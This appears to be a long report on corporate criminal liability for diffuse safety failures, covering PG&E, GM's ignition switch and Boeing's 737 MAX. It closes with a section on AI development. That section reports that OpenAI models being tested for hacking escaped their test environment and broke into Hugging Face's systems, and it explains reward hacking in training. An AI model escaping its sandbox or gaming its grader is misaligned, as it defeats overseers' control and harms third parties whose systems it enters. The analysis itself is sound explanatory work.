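Manufacturing faults, by contrast, usually develop without anyone choosing to ship a bad batch. One worker skips a cleaning step, another stops recording a test, a manager puts off replacing a machine, and eventually a bad batch leaves the factory. Among the industry's violations from 1991 to 2017, Public Citizen counted 204 for overcharging government health programmes, 117 for unlawful promotion and 63 for kickbacks, but only 12 for poor manufacturing. Settlements therefore provide much evidence about deterring dishonest marketing but very little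 about preventing contaminated or badly made drugs.

The small number does not mean factories were well run. An inspector who finds a dirty factory can demand changes without a trial, but stopping a secret kickback scheme usually takes a long investigation.

K-V Pharmaceutical is the only manufacturing case among the thirteen prosecutions of officers. Its morphine tablets were inconsistent in size, which is dangerous because a patient who takes an oversized one may get too much. The fault could easily have built up through many small lapses on a production line. Prosecutors nonetheless treated it as a choice, alleging that the chief executive had knowingly distributed the tablets, and it may have become one by the time the tablets shipped. He pleaded guilty to the misdemeanour.

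*Park* is a better example of a failure that accumulated without anyone deciding on it, although it concerned food. Doors at Acme's warehouse fitted badly, windows stayed broken, mice got in, and the people in charge of sanitation either missed the droppings or ignored them. Inspectors found the problem, and the FDA wrote to Acme's president about it. When inspectors returned two months after the letter, well before any jury heard the case, the warehouse was already cleaner.

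The threat of prosecution may have made Acme take the letter more seriously. But the FDA's first letter, about Philadelphia, carried the same threat, and Park did not fix the system in Baltimore after receiving it, even though largely the same people were responsible for sanitation there. The company cleaned up Baltimore only after inspectors visited.

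## Pacific Gas and Electric: a company convicted twice

Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) supplies power to about 16 million people in northern California. In 2016 a federal jury convicted it of felonies over how it managed its gas pipelines, and a judge put it on probation for five years. While it was on probation, its electrical equipment started the Camp Fire, for which it pleaded guilty in 2020 to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter. The dangers at PG&E had built up over decades, unlike Purdue's crimes, which were mostly deliberate deceptions.

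### A pipe that the records called seamless

At about 6.11 pm on 9 September 2010, a Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) gas pipeline called Line 132 burst under a street corner in San Bruno, near San Francisco. The blast threw a 3,000-pound length of pipe 100 feet, according to the National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, *Pacific Gas and Electric Company Natural Gas Transmission Pipeline Rupture and Fire*. Eight people died, 58 were injured and 38 homes burned down. PG&E took almost 95 minutes to shut off the gas, the Los Angeles Times' *San Bruno pipeline explosion* reported, partly because the line had no automatic or remote-controlled valves.

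PG&E made the first mistake 54 years before the explosion, when it moved the line in 1956 and installed a section with seams welded only on the outside. Its records later listed that section as seamless pipe, which engineers consider less likely to burst. On the day of the explosion, according to the state regulator, the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), staff working on a power supply 39 miles away caused a short circuit that opened the valves controlling the pressure. The pressure rose to at least 396 pounds per square inch in a line that PG&E believed could take 400. The NTSB also blamed the CPUC for failing to notice how badly PG&E checked its pipes.

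Much as at the heater company, mistakes by the people who laid the pipe, recorded it and worked on the power supply could combine to burst the line even if none of them knew of the others' mistakes. But federal safety rules required PG&E, unlike the heater company, to gather and integrate data about its pipelines so that it could find threats.

In 2014 a grand jury indicted PG&E but no individuals. After five and a half weeks of trial, a trial jury convicted the company on five of the eleven remaining safety counts. Courthouse News reported that these included failing to integrate its data and failing to identify threats to three pipeline segments, one of them on Line 132. Jurors acquitted PG&E on the other six counts, which were for failing to keep proper records of tests and repairs, according to Egelko (2016).

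The jury also convicted PG&E of obstructing the NTSB's investigation. The company had given investigators a policy under which it did not treat many of its oldest urban pipelines as high-risk, then wrote to say that the document was an unapproved draft sent by mistake. But PG&E had followed the policy from 2009 until April 2011, according to *PG&E Found Guilty Of Obstruction Of An Agency Proceeding*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California.

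### Pooled knowledge and a willful employee

To convict PG&E of the safety offences, prosecutors had to prove that it had broken the rules "knowingly and willfully". They told the grand jury that it could judge this from the actions of all the company's employees together, without identifying any one employee who was guilty. PG&E asked Judge Thelton Henderson to dismiss the indictment, arguing that no court had ever combined employees' intent in this way.

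Henderson refused in December 2015. According to *Prosecuting the Corporate Mind* (Crudo and Schalkwyk, 2017), he reasoned that a company willfully disregards its duty to follow safety rules if its employees' knowledge shows that it failed to follow them. He relied on a 1974 case in which a trucking company did nothing about violations of driver safety rules that its employees collectively knew about. This reasoning is less radical than adding up innocent purposes to make a guilty one, because it treats willfulness as ignoring a known duty, which a company can do without anyone planning it.

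The ruling is also narrower than it sounds. Covington points out that errors before a grand jury justify dismissal only if they prejudiced the defendant, so prosecutors had an easy test to pass. Solow writes in *What Does A Corporation Have to “Know” To Be Criminally Prosecuted?* that jurors at trial could pool what employees knew. But Henderson told them, in an instruction Covington cites, that they could find PG&E had acted willfully only if a particular employee had. That instruction contradicts Solow's claim that the verdict was the first in decades to rest on collective intent.

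The verdict therefore implies that somebody at PG&E willfully broke the law, although prosecutors charged no individual. Under the same jury instructions, the heater company would not be guilty of a willful offence, because all three employees acted reasonably. This would be true even if a regulation had required the company to compare what its departments knew.

Federal prosecutors have since become warier of such cases. In June 2025 Matthew Galeotti, who then led the Justice Department's criminal division, said foreign bribery cases should focus on individual misconduct instead of collective knowledge. That December, he and the deputy attorney general said prosecutors should generally seek a criminal resolution with a company only if they could also charge an individual. A later administration could reverse the policy.

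### From $1.13 billion to $3 million

The ordinary maximum fine was $500,000 per count, but the Alternative Fines Act lets a court impose twice what the offender gained or twice what the victims lost. Prosecutors first sought $1.13 billion, based on the compensation PG&E had paid. The company objected that proving each victim's losses would take "500 different mini-trials", CBS News reported, and Henderson ruled out basing the fine on those losses. This left a possible fine of $562 million, twice what prosecutors said PG&E had saved by neglecting safety.

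On 2 August 2016, four days into the jury's deliberations, prosecutors abandoned that claim as well. The maximum fine fell to $6 million, and the six acquittals then reduced it to $3 million. Henderson imposed the full amount in January 2017.

Prosecutors gave no reason for dropping the allegation. Robert Weisberg, a Stanford law professor quoted in KQED's *Prosecutors Dramatically Slash Potential Fines in PG&E Case*, suggested that they feared jurors would think they were asking for too much. The law firm Bracewell, in *U.S. Drops $562 Million Alternative Fines Act Allegation Against PG&E*, points to the difficulty of calculating PG&E's gain. A regulated utility recovers many of its costs from customers, so money it doesn't spend on pipes is not simply profit. Prosecutors would have had to work out, for each pipeline, which costs PG&E had avoided and who would have paid them. They had not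 called their expert on this during the trial, and PG&E had just asked whether the penalty phase should go ahead. Bracewell's explanation fits that timing better, though both could be true.

The alleged saving was $281 million, so the fine was about 1% of it and could not have deterred the neglect even if punishment had been certain. Brandon Garrett, a law professor who studies corporate crime, told the Associated Press in *Judge cuts potential fine after California pipeline blast* (2016) that prosecutors seemed to be giving PG&E "a massive and unexplained discount". But the CPUC had already penalised PG&E $1.6 billion in 2015. A threat of that size would outweigh a $281 million saving if the chance of having to pay exceeded

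281 ÷ 1,600 ≈ 18%

The actual chance was probably much lower, because the CPUC imposed the penalty only after an explosion, and most bad welds never cause one.

### Five years under a judge

Companies on probation must obey conditions set by a judge, who can add to them later. Henderson ordered PG&E to perform 10,000 hours of community service, at least 2,000 of them by senior employees, and to spend up to $3 million on newspaper and television advertisements about its crimes (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, *PG&E Ordered To Develop Compliance And Ethics Program*). The advertisements could cost as much as the fine. They may have worried PG&E's managers more than the fine did, if those managers dislike publicity as much as employers facing American safety inspectors do.

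PG&E also had to hire and pay for an independent monitor. The court's *Order* (2017) gave the monitor access to staff, sites and most records, and set fifteen requirements for the gas pipelines. The monitor reported every six months to the board, the prosecutors and the probation officer. If PG&E rejected a recommendation, prosecutors gave their opinion and the judge could settle the dispute. The monitor could not overrule the CPUC, and the order did not cover electricity.

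Wildfires soon exposed that gap. Fires in 2017 involving PG&E equipment killed 22 people. In November 2018 the Camp Fire destroyed the town of Paradise, and PG&E later pleaded guilty to 84 of the deaths in that fire. Judge William Alsup, who was by then supervising PG&E's probation, extended the monitor's work to wildfire prevention. When he proposed new conditions, PG&E (2019) objected that they interfered in matters lawmakers had left to regulators. He still added conditions on tree clearance and maintenance, including one that eventually made PG&E hire at least thirty tree inspectors of its own. In October 2020 the monitor reported that PG&E was missing more trees in its clearance work than before, according to the Los Angeles Times' *PG&E didn’t prioritize meaningfully reducing fire risk, monitor says* (2020).

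Alsup assessed the probation in January 2022 in *Final Comments of District Court Upon Expiration of PG&E's Probation* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2022). While on probation, PG&E had started at least 31 wildfires, which burned 23,956 structures and killed 113 people. Alsup wrote that "We have tried hard to rehabilitate PG&E," but "I must acknowledge failure," and called the company "a continuing menace to California".

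He blamed two long-standing habits. The first was leaving tree inspection to contractors, which saved money and, in his view, let PG&E defend itself after a fire by saying it had relied on professional arborists. He may have judged the company's motive too harshly, but a rule that pools only employees' knowledge does give companies a reason to contract out dangerous work. Canada's rule also counts contractors.

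PG&E's second habit was keeping the power on. On 13 July 2021 a tree fell on a remote power line serving three customers. Two had already lost power and the third had batteries, so PG&E could have switched the line off without inconveniencing anyone. The company left it live for more than nine hours while workers looked for the fault. The tree overheated and started the Dixie Fire, the second-largest in California's history.

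### Gas and electricity compared

Comparing PG&E's gas and electric businesses gives a rough test of what the conviction achieved. Both had the same owners, criminal record and judge, but outsiders had supervised gas safety closely since 2010, while the monitor did not begin examining wildfire work until late 2018.

The gas business improved. The monitor's final report, which the court published with its *Request for Critiques* (2021), describes the reforms as "real and significant". PG&E strength-tested 540 miles of pipe in two years, against a target of 500, and adapted 397 miles for internal inspection, against a target of 300. Pipeline explosions had not killed or injured any customers since San Bruno. That is weak evidence by itself, because a utility that had one such explosion every thirty years on average would have about a 69% chance of having none in eleven years. The pipe testing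 is stronger evidence, because a strength test can find a bad weld before it bursts.

Much of this work began before the conviction, however. The NTSB accepted PG&E's efforts to correct its pipeline records in March 2013, more than a year before the indictment. Ten of the court's fifteen requirements cited existing CPUC decisions or NTSB recommendations. The conviction probably helped mainly by adding an outsider who attended tests, checked the mileage and reported to a judge. Managers could also measure the work in miles, which helped.

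The threat of further punishment applied equally to the power lines, yet nearly all the deaths from PG&E's wildfires between San Bruno and late 2021 occurred during probation. If a criminal record had made the whole company more careful, we would expect to see some sign of it in how the power lines were run. The comparison is not entirely fair, because drought and heat made fires worse. PG&E says the share of its territory officially classed as high-risk rose from about 15% in 2012 to more than 50% in 2021, although the share also depends on how regulators draw the map. Alsup replied that drought was a reason to clear more trees, and estimated that PG&E was still at least seven years from catching up.

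Switching off power lines before windstorms seemed to prevent fires. PG&E had no programme for doing this when its probation began. Judge Alsup urged it to start one, and PG&E resisted before doing so. In 2019, the programme's first year, Alsup counted no fires started by PG&E's local distribution lines, and photographs showed hundreds of fallen trees and branches on lines the company had switched off. Customers complained about the outages, so PG&E relaxed its criteria for switching lines off. In 2020 a tree fell on a live line in a windstorm and started the Zogg Fire, which killed four people.

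The second change was to make lines cut out faster when something touches them. PG&E's *Response to Request for a Final Report* (2021) reports that reportable ignitions on the adjusted lines fell by about 80% compared with the previous three-year average. The figure comes from the company and covers only part of one season, but the drop is large and came in a year when ignitions had been running 40% above 2020. PG&E made the change on 28 July 2021, while the Dixie Fire was burning, and says no regulator told it to do so.

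Other pressures on PG&E were far larger than its criminal fine.

| Payment or cost | Amount |
|---|---|
| CPUC penalty over San Bruno, 2015 | $1.6 billion |
| Criminal fine over San Bruno, 2017 | $3 million |
| Fund for wildfire victims | $13.5 billion |
| CPUC wildfire penalty, 2020 | about $2 billion |
| PG&E's spending on wildfire safety over five years | about $12 billion |

Fortune (2020) reported that the wildfire penalty barred PG&E from charging customers for $1.82 billion of its costs, so shareholders had to pay. The wildfire claims also led to bankruptcy, and by late 2021 every outside director had joined since 2018. But the Zogg and Dixie fires came after the $13.5 billion victims' fund, so even a payment that large did not quickly make the grid safe. New leaders may not have had time to act, since PG&E had five chief executives and five heads of safety in four and a half years.

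The effect of safety-linked pay is harder to isolate because the court ordered a safety incentive programme alongside all the other reforms. Alsup complained in 2022 that managers were still paying themselves large bonuses while fire victims lived in trailers.

### What probation brought to light

A better case for the probation is that it forced PG&E to disclose facts that others could use. Under the original order, the public would have seen only a final report, but Alsup did much of his supervising in open court. Courthouse News reported that the monitor revealed missing and inaccurate locations in PG&E's database of dangerous trees. The same kind of error had hidden a bad weld years earlier. In November 2021 Alsup told the company and the monitor to criticise each other's reports publicly. For instance, he asked PG&E whether it had met its targets for strengthening power lines only by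 counting lines it had rebuilt after fires.

The PG&E worker who found the Dixie Fire twice radioed that a fallen tree had started it, but at the judge's hearing nine weeks later he testified that it might have been lightning. Weather records showed clear skies for at least a week before the fire. A $3 million fine would not have revealed this change in his account. The episode also supports the worry that liability makes people less candid, and the monitor found that many long-serving employees still expected retaliation for reporting bad news.

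Disclosure helps only if somebody acts on it. Prosecutors did not ask to extend PG&E's probation, and it ended on 25 January 2022. Six days later, California gave PG&E a safety certificate because the company had met the statutory requirements (University of San Diego, *Despite Shortfalls, PG&E Exits Criminal Probation and is Awarded Safety Certificate*, 2022). Two newer monitors took over parts of the court's role. One, under a civil judgment over the Dixie Fire, checks samples of PG&E's power line inspections. The other, Filsinger Energy Partners, covers both gas and electricity and supports the California Public Utilities Commission, the regulator that had missed the problems with PG&E's pipelines before 2010.

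## General Motors and Boeing: defects that came from many engineering decisions

PG&E's pipes and power lines became dangerous over decades of neglect. At General Motors (GM) and Boeing, the danger lay in the design of new products and came from choices that separate teams of engineers made over several years. These two cases are the closest precedents for a development process spread across many teams.

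### A switch that turned too easily

In 1997 GM engineers began designing an ignition switch for several models. The specification called for a torque of 20 newton-centimetres to turn the key from Run to Accessory, with a minimum of 15. In February 2002 an engineer at the supplier, Delphi, reported a reading as low as 9.5 and warned that a stiffer switch might crack or wear out early. Raymond DeGiorgio, the GM engineer in charge, told Delphi to do nothing if more torque would "destroy this switch", according to Electronic Design's *Report details engineering's role in GM Cobalt switch defect* (2014). He called it "the switch from hell" and approved it, although it didn't meet his own specification.

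A knock from the driver's knee or a heavy key ring could turn the key from Run to Accessory while the car was moving. The engine then stopped, the driver lost power steering and power brakes, and the airbags would not inflate in a crash. Disabling the airbags makes sense in a parked car, but it became deadly when combined with a switch that could slip out of Run at 60 mph.

The Saturn Ion, the first car with the switch, sometimes failed to start in cold weather. Engineers modified the switch to fix that and gave it a new part number. They paid little attention to the stalls, which were less obvious and had a different cause.

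### Why a stall counted as an annoyance

GM put the same switch in the Chevrolet Cobalt, and engines soon cut out while its own staff were test-driving the car. In October 2004 one of them filed a report that the key might turn while driving. GM closed the report without action because the part "met requirements", according to a company chronology in the records of the U.S. House of Representatives (2014). The switch was in fact far below its requirements, but the people investigating the stalls did not know that.

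GM later hired Anton Valukas, a former federal prosecutor, to find out why the recall had taken a decade. Valukas (2014), in *Examining Accountability and Corporate Culture in Wake of the GM Recalls*, told senators that engineers were fully aware of the stalls but treated them as a matter of customer convenience rather than safety. They reasoned that a driver could still steer the car, and the engineers investigating the Cobalt in 2004 and 2005 did not understand that the airbags would fail.

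That label decided what GM did next, because a carmaker has to recall cars with a safety defect but can decline to fix an annoyance if the fix costs too much. In 2005 GM considered and rejected a new key head that would have given a dangling key ring less leverage and cost less than a dollar a car. Mary Barra, who became chief executive in 2014, said Valukas had found no evidence that any employee traded safety against cost, according to DBusiness' *GM Receives 'Brutally Tough' and 'Deeply Troubling' Report*. That is probably right in a narrow sense, since the engineers thought they were weighing the cost against an annoyance.

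Some evidence is harder to explain as innocent misunderstanding. A congresswoman pointed out at the House Energy and Commerce Committee's hearing *The GM Ignition Switch Recall* (2016) that GM had recalled about 15,000 vehicles of other models in June 2004 because they might stall. In 2005 GM sent dealers a bulletin advising them to have customers lighten their key rings, but it left out the word "stalling" because customers might connect it with safety. That October an employee whose Chevrolet Impala had cut out at 45 mph wrote to colleagues, "I'm thinking big recall." GM recalled that model nearly nine years later. The Center for Auto Safety (2014), a consumer group, told Valukas that his report amounted to "a corporate defense against criminal charges". The group was right that people at GM knew stalls could be dangerous, but that does not prove the Cobalt's engineers knew about the airbags.

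The knowledge that GM needed was spread among people who did not compare it.

| Who | What they knew | By |
|---|---|---|
| DeGiorgio and Delphi | The switch was far below specification | 2002 |
| Engineers handling complaints | A knock could shut off a moving Cobalt | 2004 |
| GM's crash investigators | Airbags were failing to inflate in Cobalts | 2007 |
| A Wisconsin state trooper and Indiana University researchers | Turning the key to Accessory disabled the airbags | 2007 |
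| GM's outside lawyers | GM might owe punitive damages for its delay | 2011 |
| An expert for a bereaved family | GM had changed the switch between model years | 2013 |

The first four facts explain the deaths, and somebody had discovered each of them by 2007. GM began its recall in February 2014.

DeGiorgio made the airbag failures much harder to explain. In April 2006 he approved a stiffer switch but left the part number unchanged, so investigators could not see why newer Cobalts had far fewer failures. A safety engineer asked him in 2009 whether the switch had changed, and he said it had not, according to Fortune (2014). This makes GM a less clear-cut case than the heater company, where nobody hid anything. But even without his help, GM could have looked up when its own airbags switched off.

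### Committees without an owner

NAFUSA's *Valukas Issues GM Internal Investigation Report* (2014) quotes Valukas as writing that the "Cobalt ignition switch passed through an astonishing number of committees." He could not identify who had made the decisions. Employees described how people avoided responsibility with the "GM salute," crossing their arms and pointing at others, and the "GM nod," agreeing to a plan and then leaving the room with no intention of carrying it out.

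In March 2007, staff from the road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), asked GM about airbags that had not inflated. GM's product investigators, whose job was to find root causes, decided not to pursue the matter, and it passed to a unit that worked with the legal department on claims. After this transfer, everybody could say that someone was dealing with the problem. An investigator in the claims unit kept a chart of the crashes until 2009. A few years before the regulator's inquiry, a product safety team had tried to reproduce drivers' complaints by driving around a company car park (Insurance Journal, 2014).

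Brooke Melton died in Georgia in 2010, on her 29th birthday, after her Cobalt lost power. Her family sued, and in 2013 their expert took apart an old switch and a new one and found that they differed. GM had investigated for years without making this comparison, and took another ten months to recall the car.

### Twenty months out of twelve years

GM eventually recalled about 2.6 million small cars. By 2015 it had acknowledged 15 deaths, while Bloomberg (2015) put the number linked to the switch at 124 or more. The higher figure reflects the claims accepted by GM's compensation fund, which used a more generous test of causation.

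In September 2015 GM signed a three-year deferred prosecution agreement, forfeited $900 million and accepted an independent monitor. The two charges were concealing facts from NHTSA and wire fraud. In *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Criminal Charges Against General Motors*, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York says the crime began only in the spring of 2012, when GM staff, including supervisors and lawyers, knew that the switch could disable the airbags. GM had five days to report a safety defect but took about 20 months. Some of the staff deliberately kept the investigation "offline", outside the normal recall process.

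The charges left out most of the failure. Melton died two years before the period they covered. From 2002 to 2012, GM's mistakes were bad engineering, a wrong label and poor communication, and prosecutors had no obvious crime to charge. American law had no equivalent of Britain's corporate manslaughter offence.

Prosecutors charged no individuals. Preet Bharara, the US attorney in Manhattan, said his office had to work with existing law, even if it might have preferred a different one, Courthouse News reported. The responsible corporate officer doctrine does not cover cars, so prosecutors would have had to prove that a particular person intended to deceive, in a company where hardly anyone knew the whole story.

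Measured against the saving, the penalty was enormous. Better keys for all 2.6 million cars would have cost at most $2.6 million, so a threat of $900 million outweighs the saving if the chance of paying exceeds

2.6 ÷ 900 ≈ 0.3%

Even the regulator's civil penalty, which the law then capped at $35 million for a related series of violations (NHTSA 2014), would have been enough if the chance of incurring it had been about 7%. But in 2005 the engineers did not think they were breaking the law, so no penalty could have changed their calculation. A penalty could only have worked indirectly, by persuading senior managers to ask who was checking that stalls were harmless.

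Deterrence should have been stronger in 2012, when GM's staff did know about the defect. Toyota had disclosed in 2010 that federal prosecutors in Manhattan were investigating it over safety defects, and in March 2014 it paid $1.2 billion for misleading the public. GM's staff delayed disclosing their own defect while that investigation was under way.

### How Boeing's assumptions came to depend on each other

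In 2011 Boeing decided to put larger, more efficient engines on its 737 instead of designing a new aircraft. The engines sat higher and further forward, which tended to push the nose up in some steep manoeuvres. Engineers corrected this with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which tilted the horizontal tail to bring the nose down.

The original version of MCAS acted only if one sensor detected a steep angle to the airflow and others detected high g-forces, and it could move the tail by up to 0.6 degrees. In early 2016, after test flights revealed a similar handling problem at low speed, engineers extended MCAS to slow flight. Slow flight does not produce high g-forces, so they dropped that condition. They also let the software move the tail by up to 2.5 degrees at a time. A single faulty angle sensor could now cause MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly,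 soon after take-off.

Engineers assessing the hazard assumed that pilots would recognise an MCAS malfunction within seconds and respond as they would to a familiar fault in the tail controls. That assumption kept the official severity rating low enough for MCAS to rely on one sensor. The National Transportation Safety Board later found that Boeing had tested how pilots reacted to the tail's movement but had not simulated the sensor failure, which would have set off several alarms at once. One engineer had asked in 2015 whether MCAS was vulnerable to a single sensor failure, but Boeing went ahead with the design.

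Boeing's managers, meanwhile, wanted airlines to move pilots from older 737s to the new 737 MAX without simulator training. Investigators for the House transportation committee found that Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each plane if pilots needed simulator training. In March 2016 Mark Forkner, the chief technical pilot for the MAX, asked the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to let Boeing leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, arguing that pilots would hardly ever encounter it. The FAA agreed.

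The safety assessment relied on pilots to handle an MCAS failure, but the training plan kept them from learning that MCAS existed. It might have been defensible to leave the original version of MCAS out of the manual, or to introduce the expanded version with two sensors and proper training. On most of the planes, a separate software error also disabled an alert that would have warned pilots when the two angle sensors disagreed.

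A Lion Air flight crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, killing 189 people, and an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed in March 2019, killing 157. In both, a bad sensor reading triggered MCAS. *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026), a judgment of the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit, attributes the crashes to pilots' unfamiliarity with the changes to MCAS. This explanation covers what Boeing failed to tell pilots but omits Boeing's decision to have MCAS rely on one sensor.

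### Two pilots, three agreements and no conviction

In January 2021 prosecutors charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States, alleging that two of its technical pilots had misled the FAA about MCAS. Boeing admitted responsibility and signed a deferred prosecution agreement worth $2.5 billion, made up of $1.77 billion in compensation for airlines, $500 million for the victims' families and a criminal penalty of $243.6 million. It did not have to accept an independent monitor. Because American corporate liability starts from a guilty employee, the charge covered what the two pilots told the FAA but not the single sensor, the hazard rating or the sales promise.

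Prosecutors then tried Forkner. They said he had discovered in a simulator in November 2016 that MCAS operated at low speed and had hidden this from the FAA. He had told a colleague that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". His lawyers answered that Boeing's engineers never told him they had expanded MCAS and that he was a scapegoat. In March 2022 a jury took less than two hours to acquit him on all four counts of fraud. Prosecutors never charged the other pilot. Juries do not give reasons, but Forkner's defence was essentially that the fault lay in communication between departments, which fraud law hardly covers.

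On 5 January 2024, two days before the agreement was due to expire, a panel called a door plug blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight. Nobody died. Boeing's factory workers had opened the plug so that others could repair rivets, then closed it without its four bolts. They did not record opening it, so later inspectors did not know to check it.

That May the Justice Department notified the court that Boeing had breached the agreement by "failing to design, implement, and enforce a compliance and ethics program". The breach concerned fraud prevention, not the bolts. Boeing agreed to plead guilty, but Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the deal in December 2024, partly because of how the two sides planned to choose a monitor. In May 2025 the department signed a non-prosecution agreement instead. Fortune (2025) reported that Boeing would pay or invest a further $1.1 billion in fines, compensation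 and safety measures, and could choose its own compliance consultant in place of a monitor.

The department argued that a jury might acquit Boeing and spare it further punishment, a real risk after Forkner's trial. O'Connor dismissed the case in November 2025 because he thought he had no authority to refuse, but he said the agreement "fails to secure the necessary accountability" (Insurance Journal, 2026).

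The families lost their appeal on 31 March 2026. The Fifth Circuit held that they could no longer challenge the 2021 agreement because Boeing's breach had ended it, and that it had no jurisdiction to review the dismissal itself. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *A Fifth Circuit Bait-and-Switch to Ignore Crime Victims' Rights* (2026), the families' lawyer complained that the same court had called their challenge premature in 2023. In May the court refused to rehear the case (Curley, 2026, *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case*). No court has convicted Boeing or any of its employees over the crashes.

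### What shareholders have to prove

Boeing's shareholders got further than the families did. They brought an oversight claim in Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated. In this kind of suit, called a derivative suit, shareholders sue the directors on the company's behalf, and any damages go to the company.

Courts have called this "possibly the most difficult theory in corporate law" (Mondaq, 2021). Shareholders must set out specific facts at the start of the case, as the law firm Weil (2021) explains. They can show either that directors made no good-faith attempt to set up a system for reporting a central risk, or that directors had a system and consciously ignored its warnings. Both routes require bad faith, so even gross carelessness is not enough. Shareholders must also explain why they did not ask the board to sue, usually by showing that at least half the directors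 face a substantial likelihood of liability. At this stage they cannot question witnesses and have only public information and the records they can make the company hand over.

Most claims fail because nearly every large company has some reporting system, and even a poor one is a defence. The case that revived these claims, *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), concerned Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose products caused a listeria outbreak that killed three people. The board had no food safety committee and no procedure requiring managers to report on food safety, and its minutes showed no regular discussion of the subject. Delaware's Supreme Court let the suit proceed, treating food safety as "mission critical" for a company that made only ice cream, as Sidley's *Delaware Chancery Court Affirms Importance of Director Oversight* recounts.

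The judge in the Delaware Court of Chancery's *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* (2021) applied the same reasoning to aircraft. Boeing's board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety and did not discuss it regularly. After the Lion Air crash, the complaint alleged, directors treated the matter mainly as a problem of public relations. The judge allowed the oversight claims against the directors but dismissed the claims against officers, according to Potter Anderson's *In Re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation*. (In 2023 the same court held, in a case about McDonald's, that officers have oversight duties as well.)

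GM's shareholders had brought a similar claim over the ignition switch, and the Court of Chancery dismissed it in 2015. GM's board did have a system for reporting risks, but nobody used it to tell the directors about the switch. The court held that the shareholders were complaining only that the system should have been better. Under this doctrine, directors can be liable if they never ask about safety, but they are protected if their committees filter out the bad news. The heater company's directors would avoid liability if they had a product safety committee that met every quarter, even if it never heard about carbon monoxide.

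Boeing's directors settled for $237.5 million, all of it paid by their insurers, without admitting wrongdoing. Boeing also agreed to add a director with experience of aviation, engineering or product safety, to keep the jobs of chairman and chief executive separate, and to appoint an ombudsperson for employees who do safety work on the FAA's behalf. These reforms are sensible, and prosecutors had not required them. But the board had already created an aerospace safety committee in 2019, after the second crash, and the door plug still blew out less than two years after the court approved the settlement.

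### What changed at GM

GM recalled more than 30 million vehicles in 2014, many of them because of other ignition switches, according to Michigan Public (2015). A jump in recalls can mean worse cars or better reporting. Senator Claire McCaskill called the increase "a good sign" at a U.S. Senate hearing, and she was probably right, because GM was recalling models from as far back as 2000. GM's American sales still rose 5.3% that year, so buyers did little to punish it.

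By June 2014, 15 months before its deferred prosecution agreement, GM had dismissed 15 people, appointed a vice-president for vehicle safety, hired 35 more safety investigators and started a programme to reward staff who reported hazards. But the criminal investigation began at about the time of the recall, so fear of prosecution may have led GM to make these changes sooner.

The monitor was the only change that clearly resulted from the prosecution. His job included checking whether GM passed engineering analyses from lawsuits to the people who decided on recalls, according to the U.S. Justice Department's *United States v. General Motors Company*. This task was well chosen because GM's lawyers had understood the pattern of crashes years before the recall. Prosecutors dropped the charges in 2018.

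GM's later record is mixed. From 2016, while the monitor was at work, it repeatedly petitioned NHTSA for permission not to recall nearly six million trucks with Takata airbag inflators. NHTSA refused in 2020. GM had at least argued its case openly, which it had not done with the switch. In 2024 its self-driving subsidiary, Cruise, admitted giving NHTSA a false report that didn't mention that one of its cars had dragged a pedestrian. Cruise signed its own deferred prosecution agreement and paid $500,000. Cruise had different staff and a separate culture from GM, but it too had hidden a danger from NHTSA.

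Record-keeping also remains imperfect. In an answer to NHTSA about an engine defect, General Motors (2026) said that it had properly recorded the replacement engine's identity for only 73% of the vehicles that received one. Nobody appears to have concealed anything this time, but an investigator comparing old and new parts would again have trouble telling them apart.

### Audits and production limits at Boeing

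The prosecution had little to do with the repairs to the 737 MAX. Regulators around the world grounded the plane in March 2019. The FAA let it fly again in November 2020, after Boeing changed MCAS to compare both sensors and act only once per event. The FAA also required simulator training for pilots. A law passed that December required manufacturers to tell the FAA more about safety-critical systems. Boeing signed its first agreement with prosecutors in January 2021. The grounding cost Boeing roughly $20 billion, about eighty times the criminal penalty.

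After the door plug failure, the FAA audited Boeing's 737 factory for six weeks. Boeing failed 33 of 89 product audits, The New York Times reported. The production line still had these problems after three years under Boeing's agreement with prosecutors, which was about fraud and did not require Boeing to fix the line. The FAA limited production of the MAX to 38 planes a month until quality improved, and raised the limit to 42 in October 2025.

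A limit like this has advantages over a fine. The regulator can impose it within weeks without proving that anyone had a guilty mind, and the company can get it lifted only by showing that its work has improved. At around $50 million each, the four extra planes a month would bring in about $2.4 billion a year, ten times the criminal penalty of 2021. The limit cost Boeing much less than that at first, because a strike and its own slowdown kept production below 38 a month for most of 2024.

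Regulators can use such powers well only if they understand the danger. NHTSA missed the ignition switch defect too, according to the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Committee Report Details NHTSA Failures in GM Ignition Switch Recall* (2014). The FAA's failure was worse. In December 2018, after the Lion Air crash, its analysts estimated that the MAX might have about fifteen more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if Boeing did not change the software. The FAA let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix, and the Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed three months later.

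## OpenAI and the Hugging Face intrusion: who was at fault?

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI had told the models to hack, but only inside the test (KQED).

GM's engineers chose the strength of their switch, and Boeing's engineers wrote the rule for moving the tail. Most of a large AI model's behaviour instead develops through training, where engineers choose what the model is trained on and what is rewarded. An engineer can therefore help to produce a dangerous behaviour without ever having described it.

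### How training can teach a model to cheat

A large AI model contains billions of adjustable numbers. In reinforcement learning, developers set the model a task, let it try many times and have an automatic grader score each attempt. Software then adjusts those numbers so that whatever the model did in its high-scoring attempts becomes more likely.

The grader checks only what its designers thought to check. If it tests only whether a program gives the right output, a model that copied the program scores as well as one that wrote it. Earning a score in a way the designers did not intend is called reward hacking.

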